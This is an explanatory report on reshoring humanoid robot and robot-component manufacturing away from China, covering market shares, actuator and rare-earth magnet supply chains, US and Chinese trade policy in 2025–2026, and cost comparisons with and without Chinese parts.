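# Reshoring robot and AI hardware manufacturing: national security and dependence on China

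## Background: the robots, their makers and the meaning of reshoring

Reshoring means moving production back to the home country. In robotics, it usually refers to efforts to build robots, their parts and the computers that run them in the United States, so that American buyers no longer have to get them from China. Chinese firms sell most of the world's humanoids (robots with a torso, arms and a roughly human shape), and Chinese factories supply many of the parts for humanoids that other countries build. The US and Chinese governments now treat the supply of robots and parts as a matter of national security, and have responded with a US import ban and Chinese export licences.

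The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues in *The Robot Deficit* that automation is what makes it feasible to rebuild manufacturing in a high-wage country short of workers. If that is right, a country that cannot get robots will have trouble reshoring other manufacturing.

### The kinds of robot, and why policy separates them

Most working robots do not look like people. An industrial arm is bolted to a factory floor and quickly and precisely repeats one job, such as welding a seam or moving a part between machines. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, about 54% of the world total, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026) for the German think tank MERICS. Warehouse robots are mostly low, wheeled machines that carry shelves, bins or pallets across a mapped floor. A quadruped, or robot dog, walks on four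 legs, so it can handle stairs and rough ground. A humanoid usually has two legs, though some models roll on wheels. Humanoids are attractive because a machine with a person's reach could in principle use existing doors, tools and workbenches, whereas an arm needs a production line designed around it.

These differences matter for policy. An industrial arm stays in its cell, so governments worry mainly about who makes it and at what price, and tariffs are the natural tool. A humanoid or quadruped carries cameras, microphones and often a network connection through offices, homes and perhaps military bases. *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the Trump administration, announcing its ban on new foreign humanoids, cited "backdoors" for hackers and the "high-fidelity maps" that a roaming robot can produce. Legged robots also have military uses. The same article describes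 a video, posted by El Salvador's president, of a robot dog shooting alongside soldiers during raids in Haiti. Warehouse robots fall in between, since they move and map, but only inside one building under one owner's control.

According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026), China's new export licensing rules cover legged and wheeled robots above thresholds of 65 to 80 kilograms, well above the weight of a small consumer humanoid such as the R1, from the Chinese maker Unitree.

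### What is inside a humanoid

Actuators move the robot's joints. In a rotary actuator, an electric motor spins fast but with little force, a compact gearbox called a reducer trades speed for force, a position sensor called an encoder measures the angle, and drive electronics correct the current many times a second. Some limbs instead use linear actuators, in which a screw turns the motor's spin into a push or pull. The sensors include cameras, often a laser scanner (lidar) for depth, an inertial unit for balance, and force and touch sensors in the hands and feet. A lithium-ion battery powers the robot. An onboard computer, typically with graphics chips of the kind used for AI, runs both the fast control loops that keep the robot upright and the slower AI models that turn a camera image and an instruction into a movement. Developers train much of this software in simulation before trying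 it on a real robot. China's position varies widely by part. According to McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*, Chinese producers have 90% of the market for the permanent magnets inside motors but only 30% for driver boards and power electronics.

### Dependence, and three meanings of "made in China"

A country depends on a foreign supplier to the extent that losing it would stop production for longer, or at a higher cost, than the country can bear. A supplier with a 90% market share has little hold over a country if rivals could make the same product within a few months, but the only qualified supplier of a cheap part can have a great deal. China depends on foreign suppliers too. Chang and colleagues report that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK provide 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, and that most major Chinese robot makers work with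 chips or software from the American company Nvidia.

Reshoring is one way to reduce dependence on China. Another is allied supply, which means buying from friendly countries such as Japan, South Korea or Germany. A country that relies on allied supply gives up some control and most of the domestic jobs that reshoring would create, but it can use factories that already exist.

Whether a robot counts as Chinese depends on whether one goes by where workers assemble it, where its parts come from or who owns the company, and these criteria often give different answers. The German industrial-arm maker KUKA belongs to the Chinese appliance group Midea. Boston Dynamics, the Massachusetts firm that makes the Atlas humanoid, belongs to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai. Unitree assembles its robots in China but was among the first firms to receive Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots. Tesla,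 an American company, is developing its Optimus humanoid with a supply chain that is partly in China.

People on both sides of the debate switch between these questions, and the policies do not all address the same one. The American ban of July 2026 applies to foreign-made robots, regardless of the nationality of the maker's shareholders, while the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies applies to the company itself. China's export licences cover individual joints and software as well as finished machines. So a humanoid assembled in Texas from Chinese actuators is American by assembly, but its production would still stop if Beijing withheld the actuators.

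### The makers and their market shares

Two Chinese firms lead the humanoid market. By the consultancy Omdia's count, reported by CGTN (2026), AgiBot of Shanghai shipped over 5,100 humanoids in 2025, or 39% of the world total, and Unitree of Hangzhou shipped 4,200. UBTech of Shenzhen came third with 1,000. The American makers Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500. AgiBot and Unitree have grown fast since then. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that AgiBot shipped about 9,700 and Unitree more than 7,000 in the first half of 2026. China's industry ministry claims that Chinese-developed machines make up nearly 70% of world quadruped sales, according to Global Times' *China has over 400 humanoid robot models, surpassing half of global supply* (2026).

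China's total output of humanoids is hard to determine. Chang and colleagues put 2025 production at 12,870 in a chart and 12,800 in their text, which they call about 90% of the world total. The chart also shows 12,800 humanoids installed in China that year, which would leave almost none for export, though Chinese makers do sell abroad. The endnotes in MERICS's web edition of *Embodied AI* cite news reports about shipments, so the production figure is probably best read as a rough count of Chinese shipments.

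The published Chinese shares run from 74% to 97%, mostly because they measure different things:

- The 74% covers only five firms (Unitree, AgiBot, Leju, Booster and UBTech) and their part of world shipments. It comes from a conference in September 2026, by way of *China tech war expands to humanoid robots*, and it leaves out every other Chinese maker, including Galbot, which Counterpoint ranks third in the world.
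- The 84.7% covers all Chinese makers in 2025, by number of robots, on a total of about 14,400 Chinese shipments. By value the same study found only 53.8%, as Qianlong's *5家企业、3维评估、4类场景* (2026) notes.
- The 86% is Counterpoint's figure for the five largest makers in the first half of 2026, all of them Chinese.
- The 77.9% seems to refer to buyers: it is China's part of the nearly 25,000 humanoids that the research firm IDC counted worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Hu (2026), in *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成*.
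- The 97% is the share of Chinese makers, wherever their customers are, in a count of 19,100 by Smart Analytics Global for the same six months, which TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reported.

If the 2025 study is right that Chinese makers had 84.7% of the robots and 53.8% of the money, the average foreign humanoid brought in nearly five times as much as the average Chinese one. Chinese dominance is therefore strongest among cheaper machines. The last two figures are reasonably consistent, given that they come from different counts. Nearly all humanoids come from Chinese makers, and about a fifth of the world total is Chinese robots going abroad.

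The totals differ even more than the shares do, and differing definitions of a humanoid seem to explain most of the difference. Eastmoney's *机构：中国人形机器人企业包揽全球收入前五* (2026) reports that Frost & Sullivan, a research firm, counts 35,000 humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, including over 13,800 from UBTech, for revenue of 870 million yuan. China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that UBTech's annual results show 1,079 full-size humanoids and revenue of about 820 million yuan. If both revenue figures are on the same basis, the other 12,700 or so robots brought in around 4,000 yuan apiece, under $600, which is the price of a toy or a classroom kit. Even a single firm's total varies with the stage counted. Unitree's prospectus lists 5,716 humanoids built in 2025, 5,511 shipped and 5,215 sold, all well above Omdia's 4,200.

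The most quoted forecast comes from an official of China's industry ministry, who said in October 2026 that the country would produce more than 100,000 humanoids that year, after more than 40,000 by the end of June (Zhang, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). A Chinese industry body also counted over 40,000 shipments in the first half. Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 worldwide in the same months and forecasts a little more than 50,000 for the whole year. The ministry's figure may well include small, cheap robots that Counterpoint leaves out, and production can run ahead of sales. Either way, the 100,000 figure is a poor guide to how many humanoids could take over a worker's task.

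### What humanoids do at work today

Few humanoid robots work in factories or warehouses so far. Counterpoint finds that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 19% went to service roles such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. Of the 22,000 shipped worldwide in those six months, roughly 4,000 therefore went to factories and warehouses. By comparison, China alone produced about 773,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to Chang and colleagues.

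Humanoid robots do simple jobs in factories. UBTech's Walker robots have sorted, carried, inspected and assembled parts on trial lines, and AgiBot has placed groups of its G2 model on production lines for electronics and car components. UBTech's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". The robots struggle with fine work such as fitting cables or inserting small parts. In the most widely shared videos, they usually follow a script or a remote operator.

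The economics are also weak. Chang and colleagues put the average price of an industrial humanoid in China at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (very roughly $45,000 to $75,000). They cite a Guotai Securities estimate that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan, the cost of employing a worker for two years at 80,000 yuan a year. The estimate appears to assume that one robot replaces one worker. A robot with half a worker's output would take four years to pay for itself even at that price, unless it ran a second shift.

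Much of the demand also comes from the Chinese state. Fortune (2026) reports that many of the orders in 2025, worth over 2 billion yuan in all, came from state-owned enterprises. IDC lists government data-collection centres among the main destinations in 2026. It is hard to tell how much of this demand would remain without official encouragement.

Humanoids are moving towards more practical use. By IDC's count, the combined share of research, education, performance and government data centres fell from 83.8% in 2025 to 69% in the first half of 2026. But the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), says in *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* that humanoids in real production are limited to demonstrators and pilot projects, and it expects no mass adoption as general factory helpers in the near or medium term. If the supply of humanoids were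 interrupted today, laboratories and robot developers would therefore suffer far more than factories. The case for acting now rests largely on what humanoids may become, and on parts such as motors and magnets that other industries already need.

### Main policy steps, September 2025 to December 2026

- 2 September 2025: the US Commerce Department opens an investigation of imported robots and industrial machinery under Section 232, the law that lets the president restrict imports found to threaten national security.
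- 9 October 2025: China announces much wider export licensing for rare earths, the metals in strong magnets.
- 7 November 2025: China suspends the October rules for a year.
- 22 December 2025: the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adds foreign-made drones to its Covered List of equipment that cannot receive new authorisation for sale.
- 14 January 2026: President Trump puts a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips under Section 232.
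- June 2026: the US Defense Department adds Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, as TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026) records.
- 28 July 2026: the FCC moves against new foreign-made humanoids and quadrupeds, a step that Associated Press' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) covers.
- 30 November 2026: China announces export licences for large legged robots, robot joints and related software.
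- 29 December 2026: the Chinese licence requirement takes effect, according to Stan (2026), in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*.

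## Which robot parts come from China

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that actuators, which move the joints, make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Sensors account for 10 to 20%, computing for 10 to 15%, and the frame and battery for 5 to 10% each. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands. Building humanoids without China therefore requires, above all, another source of actuators and of the magnets, gears, screws and bearings inside them.

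For four of the parts in a joint, McKinsey estimates where the world's production capacity lies:

| Part | China | Japan | Next named country | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets in motors | 90% | 3% | United States, 3% | 4% |
| Precision bearings | 40% | 25% | Germany, 20% | 15% |
| Encoders and position sensors | 40% | 30% | Germany, 15% | 15% |
| Driver boards and power electronics | 30% | 20% | South Korea, 15% | 35% |

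### Inside the joint

A motor turns because current in its coils pushes against magnets, so stronger magnets give a robot joint more force for the same weight. The strongest common type, neodymium-iron-boron, contains the rare earths neodymium and praseodymium, and often a little dysprosium or terbium to keep it magnetic at high temperatures. Manufacturers press a fine alloy powder in a magnetic field, then sinter it (heat it until the grains fuse). China made 94% of the world's sintered magnets in 2024, up from about half in 2005, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. For the best grades, manufacturers let dysprosium or terbium soak in along the boundaries between the grains. Patents cover much of this technique, and the IEA counts only one equipment supplier outside China, whose equipment reportedly costs more than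 ten times as much.

The motors themselves are easier to find. Hips, knees and shoulders use fairly large motors that carmakers and factories also buy in volume, and McKinsey rates the risk of a shortage as low. Fingers use small "coreless" motors, whose iron-free rotors are light and turn smoothly. Three firms have over 70% of the world market for these: Maxon of Switzerland, Faulhaber of Germany and Portescap of the United States. That figure is from *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* (Cheung, 2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Chinese motor makers now supply over half of their home market, often at lower prices.

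Reducers are harder to make. A humanoid has 20 to 30 of them, and the lighter joints mostly use strain-wave gears (harmonic drives). Inside one, a rotating oval plug presses a thin, flexible toothed cup against a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth. Each turn of the motor moves the cup by only the difference in teeth, which greatly reduces the speed with almost no play. The cup must flex millions of times without cracking, and its teeth must be very accurate. Manufacturers usually machine it, which The Robot Report describes as slow and capital-intensive.

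Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan dominates this market, although its exact share is uncertain. Cheung gives it about 85% of world sales in 2023, but also gives China's Leaderdrive 15% and adds several smaller makers, so the total exceeds 100%. *Physical AI*, VerWey's 2026 primer for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts the Japanese firm's share at 80%. Its lead is much smaller in China, where it had 38% of the market in 2022 and Leaderdrive had 26% in 2023.

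Heavier joints can use rotary vector (RV) reducers, which are bulkier and last longer. Nabtesco, also Japanese, claims about 60% of the world market for reducers in medium and large robot joints. Cheung also cites the chief scientist of a Chinese rival, who says factories in China make over 80% of RV reducers. Both claims could be true, since Nabtesco makes some of its products in China. The Chinese industry depends on imports, mostly from Japan, for about 90% of its equipment for making RV reducers.

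Linear actuators can use planetary roller screws, in which several threaded rollers sit between a threaded shaft and a nut. The rollers spread the load over many lines of contact, so the screw can carry much more than a ball screw of the same size, but the threads on all the pieces have to match very closely. McKinsey considers a bottleneck even more of a risk here than for strain-wave gears, because there are few suppliers, such as Sweden's SKF, and few substitutes. China is mainly a buyer of roller screws, and imported four out of five of those sold there in 2023, according to Cheung. Cheung also reports that the often-quoted 90% share of ball screws held by Schaeffler, THK and NSK is a share of the high-end market within China, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the world.

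*Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Market Growth 2026-2032*, a market research report sold by MarketPublishers, estimates that factories made only about 15,700 roller screws for humanoids in 2025 and had the capacity to make 19,000. At ten screws per robot, that output would equip fewer than 1,600 humanoids. Chinese makers alone shipped many times that number of humanoids in 2025, so most humanoids probably have cheaper screws or none.

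Bearings, which hold the turning parts in line, and encoders must both be very accurate, because an error of a tenth of a degree at the hip moves the foot of a 90 cm leg by about 1.6 mm. Foreign firms, led by Japan's Tamagawa Seiki and Germany's Heidenhain, still have nearly half of China's encoder market, while the leading Chinese maker, Yuheng Optics, has about 9%. McKinsey sees a medium risk for encoders because plenty are on sale, but not all respond fast enough to keep a two-legged robot upright.

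Driver boards have to handle high power in a small, hot space. Infineon, STMicroelectronics, NXP and Texas Instruments now offer chips suited to humanoids, so driver boards are among the robot parts that depend least on China.

### Sensors and batteries

A six-axis force sensor, typically in a robot's wrist or ankle, measures pushes and twists in three directions. Makers need precise equipment to calibrate these sensors and have automated little of the work, and carmakers buy too few to bring costs down. ATI Industrial Automation, an American firm, leads the world market, but Chinese makers are catching up quickly. Cheung reports that Kunwei makes comparable sensors for 30% less, and that Link-touch had over 70% of sales to Chinese humanoid makers in 2024. American firms also lead in tactile sensors for fingertips, where no design is standard yet.

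China is stronger in lidar. Hesai and RoboSense lead the world market for lidar in cars, and robots can use much of the same technology. Cameras are less of a problem because Japan's Sony sells suitable ones off the shelf. Designers can also often make do with depth cameras instead of lidar.

Robot batteries may depend on Chinese materials even when their cells are made outside China. A humanoid typically carries 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, a small fraction of an electric car's battery, and South Korea's LG Energy Solution and Samsung SDI and Japan's Panasonic all compete with China's CATL to supply cells. But *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, reports that China refines 94% of the world's battery-grade graphite and 74% of its lithium.

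### A better test than market share

Battery cells show why market share alone is a poor measure of dependence. A better test asks four things about each part:

- How many other firms make it, and do they have spare capacity?
- How long would a robot maker need to qualify a substitute, that is, to test that it fits, performs and lasts?
- How many months of stock do manufacturers hold?
- Does the substitute itself need Chinese inputs?

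If Beijing withholds a part, a factory with S months of stock that needs T months to bring in a replacement stands idle for T − S months. If the replacement contains Chinese inputs that Beijing could also withhold, T must include the time to replace those inputs too.

The motor in a humanoid robot's hip can contain magnets made with dysprosium, and only about a tenth of the world's capacity to make such magnets is outside China. *USA Rare Earth commissions new magnet production line at Oklahoma plant* reports that the company was due to start filling orders from its first commercial line in the second quarter of 2026. MP Materials, which runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States, is planning a much larger plant for 2028, but customers have already committed to buying all its output, according to SMM's *MP Materials to Start Heavy Rare Earth Output by Mid-2026* (2025).

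Robots would not need much of that output. MP Materials plans to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. Even if each humanoid used 4 kg of magnets, which is only an assumption, 100,000 humanoids would take 400 tonnes, or 4% of the total. Robot makers would still have difficulty getting magnets because carmakers and the military would be served first. VerWey similarly says that suppliers of robot parts in general tend to serve their bigger markets first.

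Stocks of some rare earths and magnets seem to have been thin when China began licensing their export in April 2025. Shipments fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers cut or stopped production. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could hold a year's worth of the imports at risk, from oxides to finished magnets, at a net operating cost of only around $200 million. Industrial Info reports that the Trump administration announced a $12 billion minerals stockpile in February 2026.

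The substitute magnet would probably also need Chinese inputs. Dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, which shows that supply is scarce elsewhere. MP Materials (2026) told investors on its second-quarter call that it was commissioning a line to separate the two metals and expected to ship the first product to its magnet plant later in the year. The line's planned capacity is 200 tonnes a year. BOFIT reports that China put both MP Materials and USA Rare Earth on its export control list in June 2026, which may make it harder for them to get Chinese equipment.

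A designer could avoid rare earths altogether, usually by accepting a heavier motor. But *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, by Evidence Engineering, names three firms as dominant in patents for rare-earth-free motors, and two of them, Gree and Midea, are Chinese. The third is South Korea's LG. Redesign does help over time. The IEA reports that Japan's demand for rare earths is 30% below its 2010 level, after the government and industry responded to Chinese export controls that year. For now, the magnet still does badly on all four questions, although the stock problem has a cheap solution.

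The supply of precision bearings for the same joint is much less dependent on China. About 60% of capacity is elsewhere, with large makers in Japan and Germany. Many bearings come in standard sizes, and McKinsey expects standard types to need only minor adaptation for humanoids, although a thin bearing made for one particular joint would take longer to replace. Bearings also keep well in storage. MarketPublishers lists Austria's Voestalpine, Japan's Nippon Steel and America's Timken as typical suppliers of the steel for roller screws, including bearing steel. If China stopped selling bearings, prices would rise and some deliveries would be late, but robot production would probably continue.

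China supplies a small share of the world's roller screws, but an American company that lost a Chinese supplier would still have trouble finding another one quickly. By MarketPublishers' figures, the world had spare capacity for about 3,300 screws in 2025, enough for 330 robots at ten screws each.

### One actuator, from ore to joint

The magnet's problems begin well before the magnet factory:

1. **Mining.** China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, and the IEA lists Myanmar, Australia and the United States as the next largest producers. The 69% that S&P Global quotes from the US Geological Survey covers all rare earths, including abundant ones of little use in magnets.
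2. **Separation.** Rare earths are chemically so alike that a plant has to run the mixture through many stages to pull them apart. China did 91% of this refining in 2024, with Malaysia a distant second. The Chinese share fell to 84% in 2025, according to BOFIT, as new American projects opened and Malaysia produced more.
3. **Metal and alloy.** A plant turns the separated oxide into metal with electric current, then casts an alloy. The IEA considers this stage and magnet-making the tightest constraints outside China. Few firms elsewhere sell the electrolysis cells and casting machines, and delivery can take several years.
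4. **Magnet.** China's 94% share of sintered magnets is its highest anywhere in the chain.
5. **Motor.** A motor maker fits the magnets into a rotor and winds the coils. Firms in the United States, Europe, Japan and China all do this.
6. **Joint.** An assembler combines the motor with a reducer, bearings, an encoder and a driver board. Chinese firms are strong here mainly because they are cheap and already work at scale, and other countries have competitors.

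China's hold is therefore strongest in the steps from separation to the finished magnet, and new mines alone would not change that. Existing and announced mines outside China could produce over 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2035, but the IEA finds that planned production of metals, alloys and magnets would handle only about 18,000 tonnes, so much American or Australian ore could still go to Chinese factories.

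### Is the dependence narrower than it looks?

Most robot parts other than magnets can probably be sourced outside China. VerWey finds that no country has a complete robot supply chain, and that "hidden giants" in Japan and Germany control several important parts, from precision gears to grippers. The CSET primer, citing financial analysts, lists only planetary roller screws, six-axis force sensors and tactile sensors as humanoid parts that industry cannot yet mass-produce. China does not have a monopoly on any of these. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), an American think tank, similarly finds that China does not control most major components of factory robots, though its suppliers are growing fast and are much cheaper. The evidence from factory robots applies only partly to humanoids, because an industrial arm has six or seven motors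 and plugs into the wall, while a humanoid has to fit 20 or more actuators and a battery into a body light enough for it to carry.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is more pessimistic than CSET. It judges that China has a "decisive lead" in robotics for advanced manufacturing and that the United States has a narrow lead in cutting-edge innovation, and it warns of critical supply chain dependencies. The two assessments are compatible because SCSP compares the strength of the two national industries, whereas CSET looks at who can supply each part. For example, the United States can buy good gears from Japan even if its own robotics industry is far behind China's.

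A Chinese ranking that Chang and colleagues cite gives Japan an A for key components such as motors, reducers, screws and sensors, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. According to the same MERICS report, China controls 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid parts. Because this figure is a count of companies, a small motor workshop could count as much as Harmonic Drive Systems, so it is weak evidence about how hard Chinese parts would be to replace.

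China also buys many parts abroad. A US congressional commission found that China imports about 70% of its precision actuators and 90% of its ball screws, according to The Body Problem's essay *Sinew*. These figures may be too high. VerWey argues that a similar estimate, 75% for all robot components, probably overstates the foreign share because market analysts miss unlisted Chinese suppliers that sell only in China. It is also unclear whether such estimates count the output of foreign-owned factories in China as foreign.

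Cheaper Chinese robots can avoid many of these imports. Unitree's G1 uses reducers from Shuanghuan, a Chinese company, and SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* describes the robot as entirely free of American components. However, Unitree still trains its robots with Nvidia's software.

All of these estimates are based on limited data. CSET's *RFI Response*, a submission to the Commerce Department's investigation of robot imports, calls it "nearly impossible" to estimate demand for robots and their components, because robots have no standard bill of materials and companies rarely publish their own.

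American companies also buy Chinese parts when they have other options. The Body Problem collects reports, which Tesla has not confirmed, that Optimus uses actuator assemblies from China's Sanhua and Tuopu, reducers from Leaderdrive and roller screws from Xinjian. Harmonic Drive has a factory in Massachusetts, so Tesla could presumably buy reducers made in the US. The essay attributes the choice to price, speed and scale. It also notes that Sanhua and Tuopu buy many of their precision parts from Japan and Europe.

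Other American makers have taken a different approach. Figure AI designs its own actuators and assembles its core technology in California, and Boston Dynamics is developing actuators with Hyundai Mobis of South Korea. Both still need magnets, but they have alternatives to China for the rest of the joint. The main issue for those parts is how much more the alternatives cost.

Buyers could have fewer alternatives to Chinese parts in the future. In February 2026 Schaeffler set up a company near Shanghai to develop and make bearings, planetary roller screws, gearboxes and motors for robots, according to Yole Group's *Schaeffler sets up humanoid robotics venture in China*. A roller screw made there would come from a German supplier, but an American buyer could still lose access to it if China restricted exports. Cheung expects the American, European and Japanese lead in precision parts to fade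 over the medium to long term unless governments restrict Chinese access to the technology.

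## What it costs to build a robot without Chinese parts

In 2025 the actuators for one humanoid robot cost about $22,000 from Chinese suppliers and about $58,000 from suppliers elsewhere, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate reported by Ars Technica. *Humanoid Buy #2*, from the investment newsletter Trader Joe (2026), quotes the bank's totals for all the parts as about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them. RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) gives the higher total as $131,000 and identifies the robot as Optimus Gen 2, an earlier version of Tesla's humanoid.

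These totals come from bills of materials, which list a robot's parts and their costs. The comparison prices one robot's parts twice, first from Chinese suppliers and then from non-Chinese suppliers. The totals exclude assembly, software, warranty repairs and profit, so a maker has to charge considerably more than either one.

Actuators make up 48% of the total cost with Chinese parts and about 45% without them, both within McKinsey's range of 40 to 60%. The cost of the other parts is harder to explain. They come to $24,000 with Chinese suppliers and about $72,000 without them, or three times as much, while actuators cost 2.6 times as much. One would expect a smaller increase for the other parts than for actuators, because computers, cameras and battery cells all have large suppliers outside China, and many Chinese robots use American computers anyway. If the actuator figure leaves out the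 hands, which contain dozens of small motors and sensors, the hands may account for part of the difference. Otherwise the $130,000 total is probably too high, or the two pairs of figures come from different calculations.

The estimate also covers only one design. A company that lost its Chinese suppliers would redesign the robot around the parts it could get, which should cost less than replacing every part one for one. McKinsey puts the typical bill of materials at $30,000 to $150,000. Counterpoint estimates that the newer Optimus V3, which has more elaborate hands, will cost more than $60,000 to manufacture in the second half of 2026, even though Tesla buys heavily from China.

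The ratio between the two totals is somewhat better supported than the dollar amounts. SemiAnalysis estimates that an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. Digital Today reports that Chinese supply can cut a humanoid's manufacturing cost by up to two-thirds, but this repeats Morgan Stanley's estimate and isn't independent evidence. A reasonable working estimate is that a robot of the same design costs two to three times as much to build without Chinese parts.

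### What finished robots sell for

Retail prices differ less than the parts estimates would suggest, although few of the robots are directly comparable:

- Unitree's G1, a small humanoid, sells for 99,000 yuan (about $14,500) in China. Sun (2026), in *Nine out of Every Ten Humanoid Robots Worldwide*, puts comparable American products at around $60,000, where they are on sale at all.
- UBTech launched the Tien Kung Xingzhe, a research robot 1.7 metres tall, at 299,000 yuan, or $41,200, as Ngo (2025) reported in *China's UBTech unveils $41,000 humanoid robot*.
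- The Californian company 1X charges $20,000 for its home humanoid NEO, or $500 a month, according to Humanoid Guide's *US humanoid supply chain push tests China dependence*.
- Agility's Digit, which carries boxes in warehouses, costs somewhere between $50,000 and $100,000. This is a rough figure that the website Live in the Future inferred from the company's orders.
- Tesla's target for Optimus is $20,000 to $30,000, but China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026) says that Elon Musk has put off public sales until the end of 2027.

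Comparing the G1 with Digit, as commentators often do, exaggerates the price gap. The G1's main customers outside China in 2025 were academics and social media influencers, and Fortune judged that it would not move warehouse bins any time soon. Digit costs 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as the full-size Tien Kung, and NEO costs about 40% more than a G1.

A price also includes profit, which can be large. Unitree's average selling price has fallen to about $25,000, but its gross margin is still roughly 60%, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). If that margin applies to its humanoids, each costs about $10,000 to make, less than a quarter of Morgan Stanley's $46,000 figure for a robot with Chinese parts. That figure is therefore a poor estimate of what it costs to build the simple machines that make up most Chinese sales.

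NEO's price is even further below the $130,000 that Morgan Stanley estimates a humanoid would cost to build without Chinese parts. The design may be much cheaper to build than Optimus, 1X may still use some Chinese parts, or the company may be prepared to lose money on early sales. More than one of these could be true, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which.

Cost matters because most potential buyers are waiting for cheaper robots. In a Morgan Stanley survey that Sun describes, 62% of Chinese companies intended to buy humanoids, but 92% said they would adopt them on a large scale only if the price was below 200,000 yuan, about $29,000. American employers pay higher wages and could presumably justify a higher price, but a robot with $130,000 of parts would still need to do a lot of work to justify its price.

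### Why Chinese parts are cheaper

Scale is probably the largest cause. Suppose, for illustration, that a production line for actuators costs $20 million. A company that makes 150 robots has to recover about $133,000 from each one. At 5,100 robots, the number AgiBot shipped in 2025, the line adds about $3,900 to each, and at 100,000 robots it adds $200. McKinsey describes a trap in which suppliers will not invest in dedicated lines while volumes are low, and volumes stay low while robots are expensive. Chinese makers have got further out of this trap than American ones. Unitree told investors in its listing documents that mass production was strengthening its bargaining power with parts suppliers, according to Digital Today.

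Chinese robot makers also benefit from the scale of the country's electric car industry. Motors, power electronics, magnets and bearings for humanoids overlap heavily with those for electric cars, and China has the world's largest cluster of firms making them. A supplier that already winds motors for cars can adapt its tools and staff to robot joints, so its costs are lower from the first order. Nearby suppliers also speed up development, since an engineer who can get a revised gear in days rather than weeks can try more designs in a year.

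Labour probably explains less of the cost gap than people expect. A Chinese factory worker paid 80,000 yuan a year costs about $6 an hour. Assuming an American worker costs $40 an hour and final assembly takes 100 hours, American assembly adds about $3,400 to the cost of a robot. Higher wages also raise the price of each part, especially where technicians calibrate or inspect by hand, but those increases would have to total many times the added assembly cost to explain a gap of more than $80,000.

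Energy and capital costs matter most at particular stages of production. Turning rare-earth oxides into metal takes a lot of electricity, whereas winding a motor takes little relative to the motor's value. Strain-wave gears require expensive machine tools and measuring equipment, and customers take a long time to qualify a new supplier. A new American gear maker therefore has to finance idle machines until its first large order, and lenders will want a higher return for that risk.

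The Chinese state reduces this risk with subsidies, investment funds, and robot purchases. State Grid, the national electricity company, announced plans in the spring of 2026 to buy 2.5 billion yuan of humanoids that year, according to Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids and Robots* (2026). At 300,000 to 500,000 yuan each, that would be 5,000 to 8,300 robots.

The same note warns of excessive competition in the short run and overcapacity later, so Chinese prices may be low partly because companies are giving up profit. Unitree's 60% margin is evidence against that explanation, at least for the market leader. Margins could still be thin among its smaller rivals, or among parts makers that have to accept Unitree's terms. If so, some Chinese component prices would rise after a shakeout, and the cost gap would narrow even if American factories became no more efficient.

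Morgan Stanley's totals do not show how much each cause contributes to the cost gap. This matters because more production in the United States would reduce the costs of small scale and, over time, build a cluster of suppliers, but would do little about wages. SemiAnalysis puts the gap at 2.2-fold even for robot arms, a mature product that factories have bought for decades, which suggests that scale in humanoids alone would not bring American costs down to the Chinese level.

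### How far more production could close the gap

Manufacturers tend to get cheaper with practice, as workers make fewer mistakes, engineers simplify parts and machines run with less waste. The usual way to describe this is a learning curve:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of units made so far, C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, and b measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If costs fall 15% with every doubling, then 2^(−b) = 0.85, and b is about 0.23.

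A set of actuators costs $58,000 from non-Chinese suppliers today and $22,000 from Chinese ones. After k doublings of total output, the non-Chinese set would cost $58,000 × 0.85^k, which equals the Chinese price when k = ln(22/58) / ln(0.85), or just under six. Total output would therefore have to rise about sixtyfold. A company that has built 150 robots would have to reach about 9,400, roughly what AgiBot shipped in the first half of 2026. If the Chinese price did not change, one successful American product could close the price gap in actuators.

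The result depends heavily on the learning rate, and the 15% rate is assumed rather than measured for humanoid actuators. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of output, a twentyfold rise to about 3,000 robots is enough. If they fall only 10%, output has to rise almost six hundredfold, to nearly 90,000.

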